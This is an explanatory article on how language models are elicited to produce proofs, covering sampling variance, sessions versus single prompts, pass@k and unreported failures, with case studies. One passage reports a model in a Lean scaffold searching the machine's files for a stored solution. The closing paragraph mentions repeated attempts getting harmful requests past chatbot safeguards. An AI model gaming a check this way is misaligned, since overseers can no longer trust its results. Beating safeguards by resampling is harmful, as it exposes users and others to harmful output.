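# Why a single prompt may reproduce a proof that a language model first found in a long session, and what this means for measuring capability

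## What does it mean to elicit a proof from a language model?

A large language model is a program that continues text, trained on a very large body of writing. Users type a request, called the prompt, and read the continuation as an answer. Since at least 2025, people have used such models to prove theorems that nobody had proved before. To get a proof from a model, someone chooses the wording, attaches papers, sets a limit on computing time and tries again after a failure. This work is called elicitation, and the elicitation path is the particular sequence of prompts, replies, tools and retries that led to a result. Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) warned in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* that small details of the first prompt and the follow-ups can change the outcome, which makes results hard to reproduce. Elicitation variance is how much a fixed model's success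 on a fixed problem varies with the path and from run to run.

Suppose a mathematician works with a model for several days. Almost every approach fails, but on the fourth day the model finds a proof. A colleague then opens a fresh conversation and writes one clean prompt, and the same model returns the proof within the hour. Could the model have proved the theorem on the first morning? If so, it is unclear what the days of work contributed. If not, something other than the model changed.

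People have elicited proofs from language models both through long sessions and with single prompts. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (Liu, 2026) describes about three days of directing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol towards a proof about a random walk, then another day of repairs. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, got the solution to a 60-year-old problem of Paul Erdős from a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* connects the two approaches more closely, because the company published its attempts at ten problems and later added an appendix of prompts meant to simulate what its staff had typed by hand during those attempts.

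### How a model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a probability for every possible next token. A sampler draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it, and the model computes again. The probability of a whole answer $y_1, \ldots, y_n$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

$$P(y_1,\ldots,y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

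Each sampled token becomes part of the input for the next one. In a proof several thousand tokens long, an early token can lead the rest of the proof to use a different argument, such as induction on the degree rather than on the number of vertices. This is the main reason the same prompt gives different answers.

Some systems let users reduce the randomness by lowering the "temperature". At temperature zero the sampler always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports sending one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differed because computers round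 numbers, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The order of additions inside the chip depends on how many requests the server is handling, so other users' traffic can change which of two nearly tied tokens is picked. When Thinking Machines fixed the order, all 1,000 answers matched. This makes a run repeatable but not necessarily typical, because a trivial rewording of the prompt could still lead to a different answer.

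The model computes each token from its weights, the numbers set by training, and the text in its context window, which has limited length. The window holds the developer's instructions, the prompt, any attached documents, the output of tools and the model's own earlier replies. A conversation changes this text but not the weights. A long session can therefore affect the model's chance of producing a proof in its next reply only by changing the text in the window, and a person can copy that text into a new prompt.

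*Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (2026) describes roughly this process. ChatGPT's Pro version had failed on the problem with every prompt and every suggested strategy. The author then wrote up everything known about it as a PDF and asked the model to prove the remaining part, which it did.

Context can also matter when it contains no part of the answer. One experiment collected by Bubeck and colleagues concerns the symmetries of an equation for waves around a rotating black hole. The physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro to find them, and after five minutes it gave the wrong answer, that there were only trivial ones. In a new conversation, Lupsasca first posed the easier version for flat space, which the model solved, then repeated the original question word for word and got the right answer. The warm-up seems to explain the difference, but the account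 gives only one attempt with it and one without, so the difference could be luck.

Current models also write out long reasoning before they reply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on general-purpose AI, calls such models reasoning systems and their written reasoning a chain of thought. The chain of thought also consists of tokens, and generating it uses test-time compute, the computation spent on answering rather than on training. Users often see only a preview of it, or nothing. For this reason, *New lower bounds for the degree/diameter problem* (2026), an account of one discovery in graph theory made with ChatGPT, could analyse only the visible transcript. The chain of thought can contain ideas that the reply leaves out. When Christian Coester, a computer scientist at Oxford, was looking for a lower bound in a geometry problem, the preview of GPT-5's reasoning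 mentioned aiming for π/2. The replies never mentioned the number again, but Coester later proved this bound with the model's help. Because one message can start a long hidden search, the number of messages is a poor measure of the work behind a proof.

### Scaffolds and verifiers

A scaffold is the program around a model that gives it tools, memory, retries or parallel copies. *h1* (2026) describes a fairly simple one for writing proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. One model edits the proof file and calls tools, and Lean returns error messages. A second model reads the record of the attempt and notes what is worth keeping and which goals remain. The designers wrote some of the scaffold's instructions in response to odd failures. For example, the first model had used its access to Lean to search the machine's files for a stored solution, so they added a passage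 explaining that there wasn't one.

Scaffolds can be much larger. Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The agents started from a one-line statement of the goal and finished in eleven days. A prompt can also include instructions for the model to set up a scaffold. Scientific American described a successful prompt in which OpenAI told the model to delegate its work to as many as 64 agents in parallel. In the published text, OpenAI also tells the model to keep launching new rounds of search when the first ones fail.

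The verifier checks the result, and can be an expert, a second model or a proof checker such as Lean. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) defines a formal proof as a list of statements $A_1, \ldots, A_n$ in which every $A_i$ is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, some $A_j$ and the implication $A_j \Rightarrow A_i$. Checking such a list requires no insight, so a computer can do it. Ordinary mathematical prose is harder to check. Finding the random-walk proof took three days, but Liu was still checking it line by line when the paper appeared.

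A verifier also gives the model feedback it can use when a proof fails. In *Case study* (2026), an exercise in proving the square root of 2 irrational, a person passed each lemma to Claude and ran the resulting proof through a checker. If the checker rejected it, the person sent Claude the first incorrect step, and Claude tried again. The person supplied a hint, or the proof itself, only when the attempts stopped converging. A short program could have forwarded the error messages, but the hints came from someone who could see where the proof should go.

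### Single prompts, sessions and "one-shot"

In a single-prompt run, a person sends one message and then does not intervene, however long the model computes. A session is a conversation of many turns in which a person or a program reacts to the model's replies. The two can overlap, since one message may start a scaffold that then runs a session with the model without human help. The relevant difference for the puzzle is whether a person added anything after the first message. Anthropic's Fermat run only just counts as a session, since people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement but wrote no mathematics.

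Many people call a single-prompt run "one-shot". Abramov (2026), in *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway's Conjecture*, uses "one-shotting" for early attempts that simply told the model to solve the problem. Those attempts failed, and the Lean proof took a month. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, use "one-shot" for a test in which two models received only the statement of a theorem, with no hint about its solution.

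In machine learning, "one-shot" has an older and different sense. A "shot" is a worked example placed in the prompt, so a one-shot prompt contains one solved problem, and a prompt with only the bare statement is zero-shot. The examples can help a good deal. *LLMs with in-context learning for Algorithmic Theoretical Physics* (2026) gave a model nine problems. The model solved five with ten worked examples in the prompt and also five with three broadly chosen examples, though the problems it failed were mostly different. Three examples tailored to the problems gave the best score. A reader who sees "one-shot proof" should check which sense the writer meant.

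### Three senses of "can prove it"

In the narrowest sense, a model's capability is the probability $p$ that it produces a correct proof when given one fixed prompt. We can estimate $p$ by sending the prompt many times, each in a fresh conversation. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines capability more broadly, as average performance over a range of questions and prompts that stays above a baseline and holds under small rewordings, so a success that depends on one lucky phrasing would not qualify.

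A second sense of eliciting a proof concerns how often the model succeeds within a stated budget, which might be a number of attempts, a sum of money or an amount of computation. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) classifies tasks by the probability that a model solves them within a computing limit. The classes range from practically impossible to reliably solvable, with lucky guesses in between.

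People who announce that a model "proved" something usually have a third sense in mind, the best result under any known path. One success is enough, but this figure depends on how hard people have looked. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report the abilities of AI, draws on the observation that models which fail without tools or scaffolding often succeed under better elicitation. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test got from a model and what better elicitation would get. *Frontier Lag* argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration.

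A simple formula links the fixed-prompt rate to a budget of attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$, and $k$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The probability that at least one succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p$ at 1%, an even chance of a proof takes 69 attempts. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) separates the two quantities by running each question 20 times per model and counting both "correct runs" and "solved questions", those with at least one correct run. A model with a 5% chance of success per run has a 64% chance of solving the question in 20 runs. In practice, testers have to estimate $p$. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't cover the turns of a session, where each reply follows from the failures before it. A correct proof among the $k$ candidates is useful only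 if someone or something can pick it out.

An invented example shows how much the three senses can differ. Model A proves a certain lemma from the bare statement 1% of the time, at $2 an attempt. Model B succeeds 4% of the time, at $20 an attempt. The budget is $100, and Lean checks every proof. Someone has also spent three days in a session with A and found a helpful substitution. With the substitution in the prompt, A proves the lemma 90% of the time. Nobody has held such a session with B or given B the substitution.

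| Sense of capability | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, bare statement | 1% | 4% |
| Success rate within $100, bare statement | 39% (50 attempts) | 18% (5 attempts) |
| Success rate per run, best known path | 90% | 4% |

B is better in the first row and A in the other two. A's lead in the last row may be due more to those three days than to any difference between the models, since B might do just as well with the same substitution. It is also debatable how much of the 90% should be credited to A, because the prompt contains an idea that A almost never reached from the bare statement.

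### Candidate causes of the puzzle

Five things could explain why one clean prompt succeeds after days of failure, and more than one may apply in the same case.

1. Chance: the proof may have had a modest probability on every attempt, so that the session ran into bad luck and the clean prompt into good.
2. Hints: the person writing the clean prompt may have put part of the solution into it, perhaps a key lemma or just the choice of method, after learning it from the session.
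3. Wording and computing budget: the clean prompt may state the task more clearly, or allow the model more computation, without giving away any mathematics.
4. Effects of conversation: the dead ends in a long context may have held the model to bad approaches that a fresh start avoids.
5. Flaws in the comparison: the model, its tools or the standard of checking may have changed between the two runs, or the finished proof may have reached the model through training data, a web search or the prompt, which researchers call contamination.

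## How have AI proofs been found in practice?

People have contributed very different amounts of mathematics to recent AI proofs. Some chose the approach and guided a model for days or weeks, while others sent only one message.

### Sessions steered by a mathematician

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's model. In July he had used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

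Alpöge set the direction. Stepanov had already proved a similar statement in a simpler setting called function fields. His proof depends on multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function vanishes at one point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Two ideas worked together in a toy version of the problem, and Alpöge guided Claude to the matching situation for the primes, where a chain of constructions called theta lifts could replace multiplicity. Claude then outpaced him and supplied much of the technical argument. For instance, it suggested using a chain of √X lifts for a sum of length X over the prime powers. Alpöge says he has little mastery of some of the mathematics involved. His timeline, which Claude compiled, starts on 6 October and lists mathematical steps instead of prompts, so it doesn't show how many turns the work took.

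Alpöge released the proof only as about 17 million lines of Lean. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes compiling all 175,187 files and running the proof through two independently written checkers. Neither reported an error, and the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A readable account took longer, and Rubinstein's 265-page guide, dated 22 November, still assumed thirteen statements without proof.

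Claude had failed at the same problem a few months earlier. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a request to attempt the Riemann hypothesis had produced only a by-product, a new result about the zeros of the zeta function. The model may have improved between the two attempts, so Alpöge's guidance may not fully explain the later success.

The proof about Kac's walk took less time to find, but it is less certain. The walk repeatedly picks two of $n$ coordinate axes at random and rotates space by a random angle in the plane they span. The question is how many steps are needed to make the overall rotation close to uniformly random. At least about $n^2$ steps are needed, and earlier in 2026 two mathematicians had shown that about $n^2 \log n$ are enough. Liu's paper of 29 August removes the logarithm from this upper bound.

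Liu supplied the problem, the source papers, the target of $n^2$ and the strategy, and decided which approaches to keep. GPT-5.6 Sol ran inside Codex, OpenAI's programming scaffold, with parallel agents that worked on limited subproblems or looked for errors. The agents found counterexamples to several overly strong intermediate claims, which Liu removed. A collaborator then had Claude Opus 5 audit the manuscript twice. Liu treats agreement between AI agents as a reason to check further, and calls the paper a preliminary proof report. The figure of three days of search and one day of repair is Liu's own reconstruction.

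### Three evenings on Nesterov's method

Jang and Ryu (2025), in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*, settled a question about a widely used algorithm. The method dates from 1983 and looks for the lowest value of a function by moving downhill with momentum. Mathematicians knew that the function values approach the minimum quickly. They didn't know whether the points themselves settle down when a function has many lowest points, or keep drifting among them. Ernest Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, started with a simplified version in which time runs continuously and the position $X(t)$ obeys

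$$\ddot X(t) + \frac{3}{t}\dot X(t) + \nabla f(X(t)) = 0$$

The search took three consecutive evenings in October 2025, from 8 pm to midnight, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT as research partner in mathematical optimization* (2026). Jang and Ryu estimate that about 80% of GPT-5 Pro's arguments were wrong. Ryu corrected mistakes, kept the sound steps in a growing prompt and abandoned dead ends. The search went through nearly a dozen approaches before one worked, according to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5 helped mathematician Ernest Ryu solve a 40-year-old open problem* (2025).

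The published accounts differ about who finished the proof. Jang and Ryu credit ChatGPT with the final argument. According to OpenAI's article, ChatGPT's decisive suggestion was wrong as written, but Ryu saw what was useful in it and developed it into a proof.

The argument itself is short. For any lowest point $z$, with $f_\star$ the lowest value, define an energy

$$E_z(t) = t^2\,(f(X)-f_\star) + \tfrac12\,\lVert t\dot X + 2(X-z)\rVert^2$$

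This energy never increases and never falls below zero, so it approaches a limit. Now suppose the path keeps returning close to two lowest points, $z_1$ and $z_2$. Subtracting one energy from the other cancels the terms that contain $f$. It leaves an equation for $h(t) = \lVert X-z_1\rVert^2 - \lVert X-z_2\rVert^2$, which compares the squared distances to the two points:

$$t\,h'(t) + 2h(t) = E_{z_1}(t) - E_{z_2}(t)$$

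The right-hand side has a limit, so $h$ does too. But $h$ is close to $-\lVert z_1-z_2\rVert^2$ when the path is near $z_1$, and close to $+\lVert z_1-z_2\rVert^2$ when it is near $z_2$. Since $h$ has a limit, these two values must be equal, so $z_1 = z_2$. Ryu and several other researchers had missed the subtraction in earlier attempts.

Jang and Ryu then used one prompt to extend the result to the real algorithm, which moves in discrete steps. They gave ChatGPT the continuous proof and the theorem they wanted, and told it to adapt the ideas. They think they could have done this part themselves in a day or two. Another group, starting from the public announcement of the continuous result, independently proved the discrete result within days.

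Ryu checked the continuous argument repeatedly and had a student verify it. The team took less care over a side result, which covered the equation with the 3 replaced by smaller numbers. They posted the side result and later found an error that invalidated its whole argument.

### A month without a specialist

Dan Abramov, a programmer who describes himself as a beginner in mathematics, wanted to find out whether someone could solve an open problem without understanding it. The problem concerns omnific integers, which are the whole numbers of a system, invented by John Conway, that also contains infinite quantities. Conway conjectured in 1976 that if $ab = cd$, then there are omnific integers $e, f, g, h$ with

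$$a = ef,\quad b = gh,\quad c = eg,\quad d = fh$$

This is familiar for ordinary whole numbers. For example, 10 × 21 and 6 × 35 are equal because both are 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 with the factors grouped differently.

Abramov chose the field and let Claude choose the problem. Claude picked this conjecture because two mathematicians had recently reduced it to a question about whether certain infinite series behave like prime numbers. Abramov then asked which papers Claude wanted, converted them into a format it could read more easily, and told it to pursue its preferred approach. Claude first searched for a counterexample, which couldn't have worked because the conjecture turned out to be true.

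After a month of work in his free time, Abramov had a Lean proof, which he described in September 2026. It passed the mechanical checks of a public registry of Lean proofs. Such checks can't establish whether the formal statement means what Conway meant, so Abramov also asked a few people who knew Lean and the field, and they thought it did. When he published his account, no mathematician had independently reviewed the proof. Still, the case shows that the person steering a long session doesn't need to be able to judge the mathematics if a proof checker can verify it.

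### A ten-page prompt

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro solved a problem that Phillip Kerger, who works on optimization at the University of California, Berkeley, had worked on intermittently for about a year. The task is to find the lowest value of a convex, or bowl-shaped, function of $d$ variables by asking for its value at chosen points, without learning its slope. A method from 1996 needs roughly $d^2$ questions, but nobody had been able to rule out a method that needs only about $d$. *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (Kerger, 2026) rules this out for deterministic methods by proving that they need at least about $d^2/\log d$ questions. Kerger credits the solution to the model rather than to himself.

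The proof uses an adversary who answers each question so that many functions stay compatible with all the answers so far. After about $d^2/\log d$ questions, two of the compatible functions still have lowest points so far apart that no single final answer is good enough for both.

Kerger's prompt is about ten pages long. It defines the problem, summarises earlier work and lists results that would not count, such as a better lower bound that still leaves a gap. It allows up to 64 agents at once, suggests approaches for them to try and gives long lists of errors to look for. It tells the model to assume a complete solution is possible. Kerger modelled the prompt on the one OpenAI had used to obtain a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture.

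GPT-5.6 Sol also helped write the prompt, drawing on the literature and on Kerger's earlier ideas. The prompt's list of candidate constructions includes the maximum of several linear functions, the kind of function the proof uses. Some of Kerger's year of work therefore carried over into the new chat through the prompt.

The model worked for 148 minutes and returned a proof that roughly $d^2$ questions are necessary for answers with an error of order $d^{-3}$, which is very small when $d$ is large. A lower bound is stronger if it also holds for less accurate answers. To get the stronger theorem that was published, Kerger opened a second chat with a similar prompt and the first proof attached. After another 230 minutes, the model had extended the result to errors of order $d^{-1/2}$.

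Kerger checked the proofs himself and published the first prompt in full, with links to both chats. Lean has confirmed only the weaker result, because its libraries lack some of the geometry that the stronger one needs. The model could use up to 64 agents, but it may have used fewer.

### 372 results and an unknown number of failures

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a large batch of results from an unreleased internal model. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) gives the number as 372. Each result solves an open problem in mathematics or theoretical computer science, or makes substantial progress on one. OpenAI said a single agent, given a single prompt, had produced almost all of them. Dent (2026) writes "most" rather than "almost all" in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

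OpenAI's claim describes only successes, so we can't tell from it how often a single prompt works or whether long sessions are unnecessary. Suppose the model tried each problem once. If it tried 400 problems to get 372 results, a single prompt worked 93% of the time, but if it tried 10,000, a single prompt worked less than 4% of the time.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the company consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and put its results in a public repository, with Lean versions of proofs and rules for corrections and citations. These materials don't include the number of failed runs. OpenAI did publish its failures for First Proof, and later withdrew its claim to have solved one of the ten problems.

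The term "single prompt" also doesn't specify what the prompt contained. It could be just the problem statement or something like Kerger's ten pages. A person may have spent a long time choosing problems that looked ready to be solved.

### The same model, both ways

Measuring what a long session adds requires trying the same model on the same problem both in a long session and with a single prompt. Hardly anyone has done this. Of the cases here, both were tried only for the proof about Nesterov's method.

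After the announcement, the computer scientist James R. Lee sent Jang and Ryu a single prompt that he had used with GPT-5 Pro. It states the continuous problem, asks for a proof that the path converges and forbids web search. It ends by suggesting that the model consider pairs of possible limit points and follow what happens to them over time. Jang and Ryu tried the prompt that October and got what they call a complete and correct proof on the third attempt. They consider the closing suggestion a mild hint, though it points towards the step that Ryu had missed for years. OpenAI's article, published a month later, still described GPT-5 as unable to assemble the full proof on its own.

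However, the reply that Jang and Ryu print has a gap. GPT-5 Pro built its own energy:

$$F_z(t) = t^2(f(X)-f_\star) + \Big\lVert X-z+\tfrac t2\dot X\Big\rVert^2 + \tfrac{t^2}{4}\lVert\dot X\rVert^2 - \int_{t_0}^t s\,(f(X(s))-f_\star)\,ds$$

The reply shows that $F_z$ never increases, then asserts without proof that it is bounded below. Later steps depend on this assertion. Because the formula subtracts the integral, $F_z$ can be bounded below only if the integral stays finite as time goes on. Earlier in the same paper, Jang and Ryu explain that known techniques fail to establish this, and they conjecture that the integral may be infinite.

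The reply to the single prompt contains the decisive idea, subtracting the energies of two candidate limits, which had taken three evenings to find in the long session. Its proof is incomplete, but a reader who knows the standard energy $E_z$ can repair it by following the published proof. The session's arguments also needed an expert to repair them. Whether the reply counts as a success depends on how strictly someone checks it.

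Jang and Ryu also report that GPT-5 and later versions fail when asked to prove the result for the real algorithm directly. One message had been enough when the prompt included the continuous proof. This suggests that the material in the prompt mattered more than the number of messages, although Jang and Ryu don't say how many direct attempts failed.

Other cases come close to a comparison, but more than one thing changed in each. Kerger failed with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 before succeeding with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one failed session, he told GPT-5.5 Pro which family of functions to use, and then mostly told it to keep going. Since the prompt and the model both changed, either could explain the success. In Abramov's case, short attempts at Conway's conjecture failed and long work succeeded, but a month of material had accumulated in between.

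Different models have sometimes reached the same results. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports Alpöge's claim that Claude Fable reproduced about half of Astra's ten results within 24 hours, using a generic prompt and no internet access or human help. If the claim is true, a second model could solve those problems without specialised prompting, but this doesn't show how either model would have done in a long session.

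Something similar happened with a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster found a solution through a long collaboration with several models, and OpenAI's internal model also produced one. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster says he doesn't know how OpenAI reconstructed the details of his and Alpöge's approach so quickly, and he asked whether its model had access to his prompts. Until that is known, nobody can treat the two solutions as independent.

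| Result | Model and date | Path | What people supplied | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Claude, November 2026 | Weeks of guided work | Line of attack | Lean, with two independent checkers |
| Kac's walk | GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | About 3 days, plus 1 of repair | Problem, papers, target, strategy | AI audits; human check unfinished |
| Nesterov's method, continuous | GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | About 12 hours over 3 evenings | Selection and correction of ideas | Ryu and a student |
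| Conway's refinement conjecture | Claude, September 2026 | A month of free time | Choice of field, papers, persistence | Lean; a few readers of the statement |
| Nesterov's method, real algorithm | ChatGPT, October 2025 | 1 prompt | The continuous proof | The two mathematicians |
| Function values only | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, July 2026 | 2 prompts, 378 minutes in total | Ten-page prompt after a year's work | Kerger; Lean for the weaker result |
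| Nesterov's method, continuous, repeated | GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 1 prompt, third attempt | A hint about pairs of limit points | The two mathematicians; printed proof has a gap |
| 372 results | Internal OpenAI model, October 2026 | Almost all 1 prompt to 1 agent | Prompts of unknown content | Lean versions of proofs; failures unknown |

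## How much of the difference is chance?

Suppose a model proves a certain theorem in 2% of attempts, however people word the request. The average wait for a first proof is 1/0.02, or 50 attempts, but individual waits vary widely. Of the people who make 50 attempts, 36% get no proof at all. Sixty attempts succeed about 70% of the time:

$$1-0.98^{60} \approx 0.70$$

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, a mathematician could fail fifty times over several days, then open a new conversation and get the proof at once, even though neither the model nor the prompt had improved. But the earlier failures don't raise the new attempt's chance above 2%, so luck is a poor explanation if only one person was trying and a much better one if many people were.

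### Unreported failures

If a prompt has a 2% chance of producing a proof and 100 people each send it once, the probability that at least one of them gets a proof is $1-0.98^{100}$, about 87%. The person who succeeds writes about it and the others mostly don't, so readers hear about a prompt that worked the first time.

A reported success is much weaker evidence when failures go unreported. Suppose the prompt contained a hint that raised the success rate from 2% to 90%. If one person announces a test in advance and it succeeds, the success is 45 times as likely with the hint as without it. But if 100 people try and only successes become public, readers will hear of at least one 87% of the time through luck alone, and almost always if the hint works. The report then hardly favours the hint over luck. Running the successful prompt ten more times would help distinguish them, since a 90% rate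 should produce about nine proofs, while a 2% rate has an 82% chance of producing none.

Jang and Ryu got their answer about Nesterov's method on the third attempt with Lee's prompt. If the prompt worked only 2% of the time, three attempts would include a success about 6% of the time, so the true rate was probably higher, unless other people had tried similar prompts and not reported the results.

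People also tend to stop once they have a proof, which distorts even an honest count. Someone who succeeds on the fifth attempt may report a 20% success rate. If many testers face a true rate of $p$, stop at their first success and report one divided by the number of attempts, the average of their reports is

$$\frac{-p\ln p}{1-p}$$

For a true rate of 2% this gives about 8%, four times too high.

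### When attempts don't have equal chances

The 87% figure assumes that every attempt has the same chance. Suppose instead that a model can never prove half the theorems on a list, and proves each of the others in 4% of attempts. The average is still 2%. But 100 attempts at every theorem now solve only about 49% of the list:

$$\tfrac12 \times 0 + \tfrac12\,(1-0.96^{100}) \approx 0.49$$

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that variation between problems lowers the chance that repeated attempts will succeed. If $s$ is the average success rate of a single attempt, then $n$ attempts succeed at a rate of at most $1-(1-s)^n$, and they reach it only when all problems are equally hard. This is because the chance of $n$ failures, $(1-\theta)^n$, is a convex function of the success rate $\theta$, so its average over problems with different rates is higher than its value at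 the average rate. In released logs of repeated attempts, they found almost no dependence between attempts at the same problem, so the formula should work well for a single problem with a fixed rate.

Someone with only one theorem doesn't know which half of the list it belongs to. Twenty failed attempts raise the probability that it is one of the impossible ones only from 50% to 69%.

The turns of a session aren't independent, so a session can be less likely to produce a proof than the same number of separate attempts. Suppose one conversation in ten starts on a promising approach and then has a 20% chance of a proof at every turn, while the other nine never find one. The first reply in a new conversation succeeds 2% of the time, as before. Fifty separate prompts include a success 64% of the time, but one session of fifty turns succeeds only 10% of the time. A mathematician who counts those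 turns as fifty attempts will think the model has had a much fairer trial than it has. In this example, a fresh prompt gives a stuck mathematician another chance to start on a promising approach, and that may be all it contributes.

Successive turns can also do better than separate attempts, since the model may learn from its failures. Balachandran, Chen and colleagues therefore tested the two separately in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*. In one set-up, models answered the same question several times independently. In the other, a model that had answered wrongly received feedback from a second copy of itself, which had the correct answer but didn't reveal it, and then tried again. Even this feedback shows that the last answer was wrong, information the model would not have in a fresh attempt.

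### Eleven identical runs

The best record of how chance affects results on a research-level problem is Bartosz Naskręcki's *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*. Naskręcki had contributed the problem, in arithmetic algebraic geometry, to the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. The answer is one large whole number. A leading model, unnamed in the analysis, tried the problem eleven times under identical conditions and got the correct answer once. In each run it could write and run code, used roughly 100,000 or more reasoning tokens and had no memory of earlier runs.

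Naskręcki divides the official solution into seven steps but describes them only in general terms, to keep the problem secret. The table shows how far the ten failed runs got with each step.

| Step | Found | Partly found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify a lower-dimensional structure | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2. Compute a key numerical invariant | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 3. Recognise that the objects belong to a special class | 0 | 7 | 3 |
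| 4. Derive explicit auxiliary objects | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 5. Express the count through those auxiliary objects | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 6. Work out which subsets satisfy the constraints | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 7. Use a symmetry to simplify the final calculation | 0 | 1 | 9 |

In the first 20–30% of its tokens, every run computed a key quantity, tested small cases by brute force and related two ways of counting the solutions. The runs then diverged. The best failed run, run 9, found four steps in full but missed the symmetry in step 7. Run 3 found part of that symmetry but still submitted zero as its answer. Together, the ten failed runs contain only four of the seven steps in full, so combining their best parts would not be enough to produce the solution.

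A long chain of steps can make success rare even when a model is fairly good at each one. If the seven steps were independent and equally hard, a model with a 71% chance at each would complete all seven about 9% of the time, or about one run in eleven. The actual steps differed greatly in difficulty, and the last seems to have been the main obstacle.

The amount of work varied less than the results. The transcripts of the ten failures ran from 1,909 to 3,235 lines. How the model used its tokens varied more. Six runs submitted code and used 30–40% of their tokens to develop algorithms. Runs without code used 25–30% on deliberating and hedging. Three of these guessed the answer from small cases and came out 6.4–6.8% too high, and two submitted zero. Balachandran and colleagues also observed, on easier tasks, that the number of tokens can vary greatly when a question is repeated, even if the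 model answers correctly every time.

Naskręcki concludes that writing code leads to more rigorous reasoning. The six runs with code had an average printed score of 4.0 out of 7, and the other five averaged 1.0. (The analysis gives 3.4 and 0.6 because it omits the successful run from the first average and run 3 from the second.) But better understanding may lead to more code, since a model that has understood more of the structure has more to program. The scores are also rough. Naskręcki produced the analysis with the help of Claude Code, and for every failed run the marks for the separate steps add up to half a point or a point more than the printed score.

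One success in eleven runs suggests a rate of 9%, but it is compatible with true rates from about 0.2% to 41%. A model with a true rate of 2% would succeed at least once in eleven runs about 20% of the time. The successful run was the last one and was labelled "Final". If the testers stopped because they had a correct answer, 9% is probably too high, though the analysis doesn't give a stopping rule.

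In the successful run, the model called its answer "our best guess". It expressed similar doubts in the failed runs, so its stated confidence would not have helped anyone choose among the eleven answers, and only someone who already had the solution could tell which was right.

### Thousands of attempts

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tried the same thing on a much larger scale, sampling up to 10,000 independent answers per problem from models that are now old. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000. A DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. For the bugs, an attempt meant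 a whole exchange of many turns between the model and its scaffold, and it makes sense to count a whole session as one attempt too.

More attempts didn't always help. Another family of models, Pythia, solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

Coverage $c$ often followed a simple law in the number of attempts $k$, with positive constants $a$ and $b$:

$$-\log c \approx a\,k^{-b}$$

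This is surprising. For a single problem, the chance of failing every time, $(1-p)^k$, shrinks exponentially. A power law such as $k^{-b}$ shrinks far more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that failure falls exponentially on each problem and traced the slow average to a few very hard problems. An invented set of three problems shows the effect:

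| Success rate per attempt | Solved within 10 attempts | Within 100 | Within 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| Average | 37% | 55% | 88% |

The average keeps rising slowly with more attempts because the model starts to solve harder problems as it finishes the easier ones. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a power law with exponent $b$ appears when the number of problems with success rate near $p$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$ for very small $p$. They found roughly this pattern in the data of Brown and colleagues and in attempts to get past the safeguards of chatbots. For one chatbot, every harmful request got through within the allowed number of attempts. The data for that chatbot had no tail of very hard cases and did not follow a power law.

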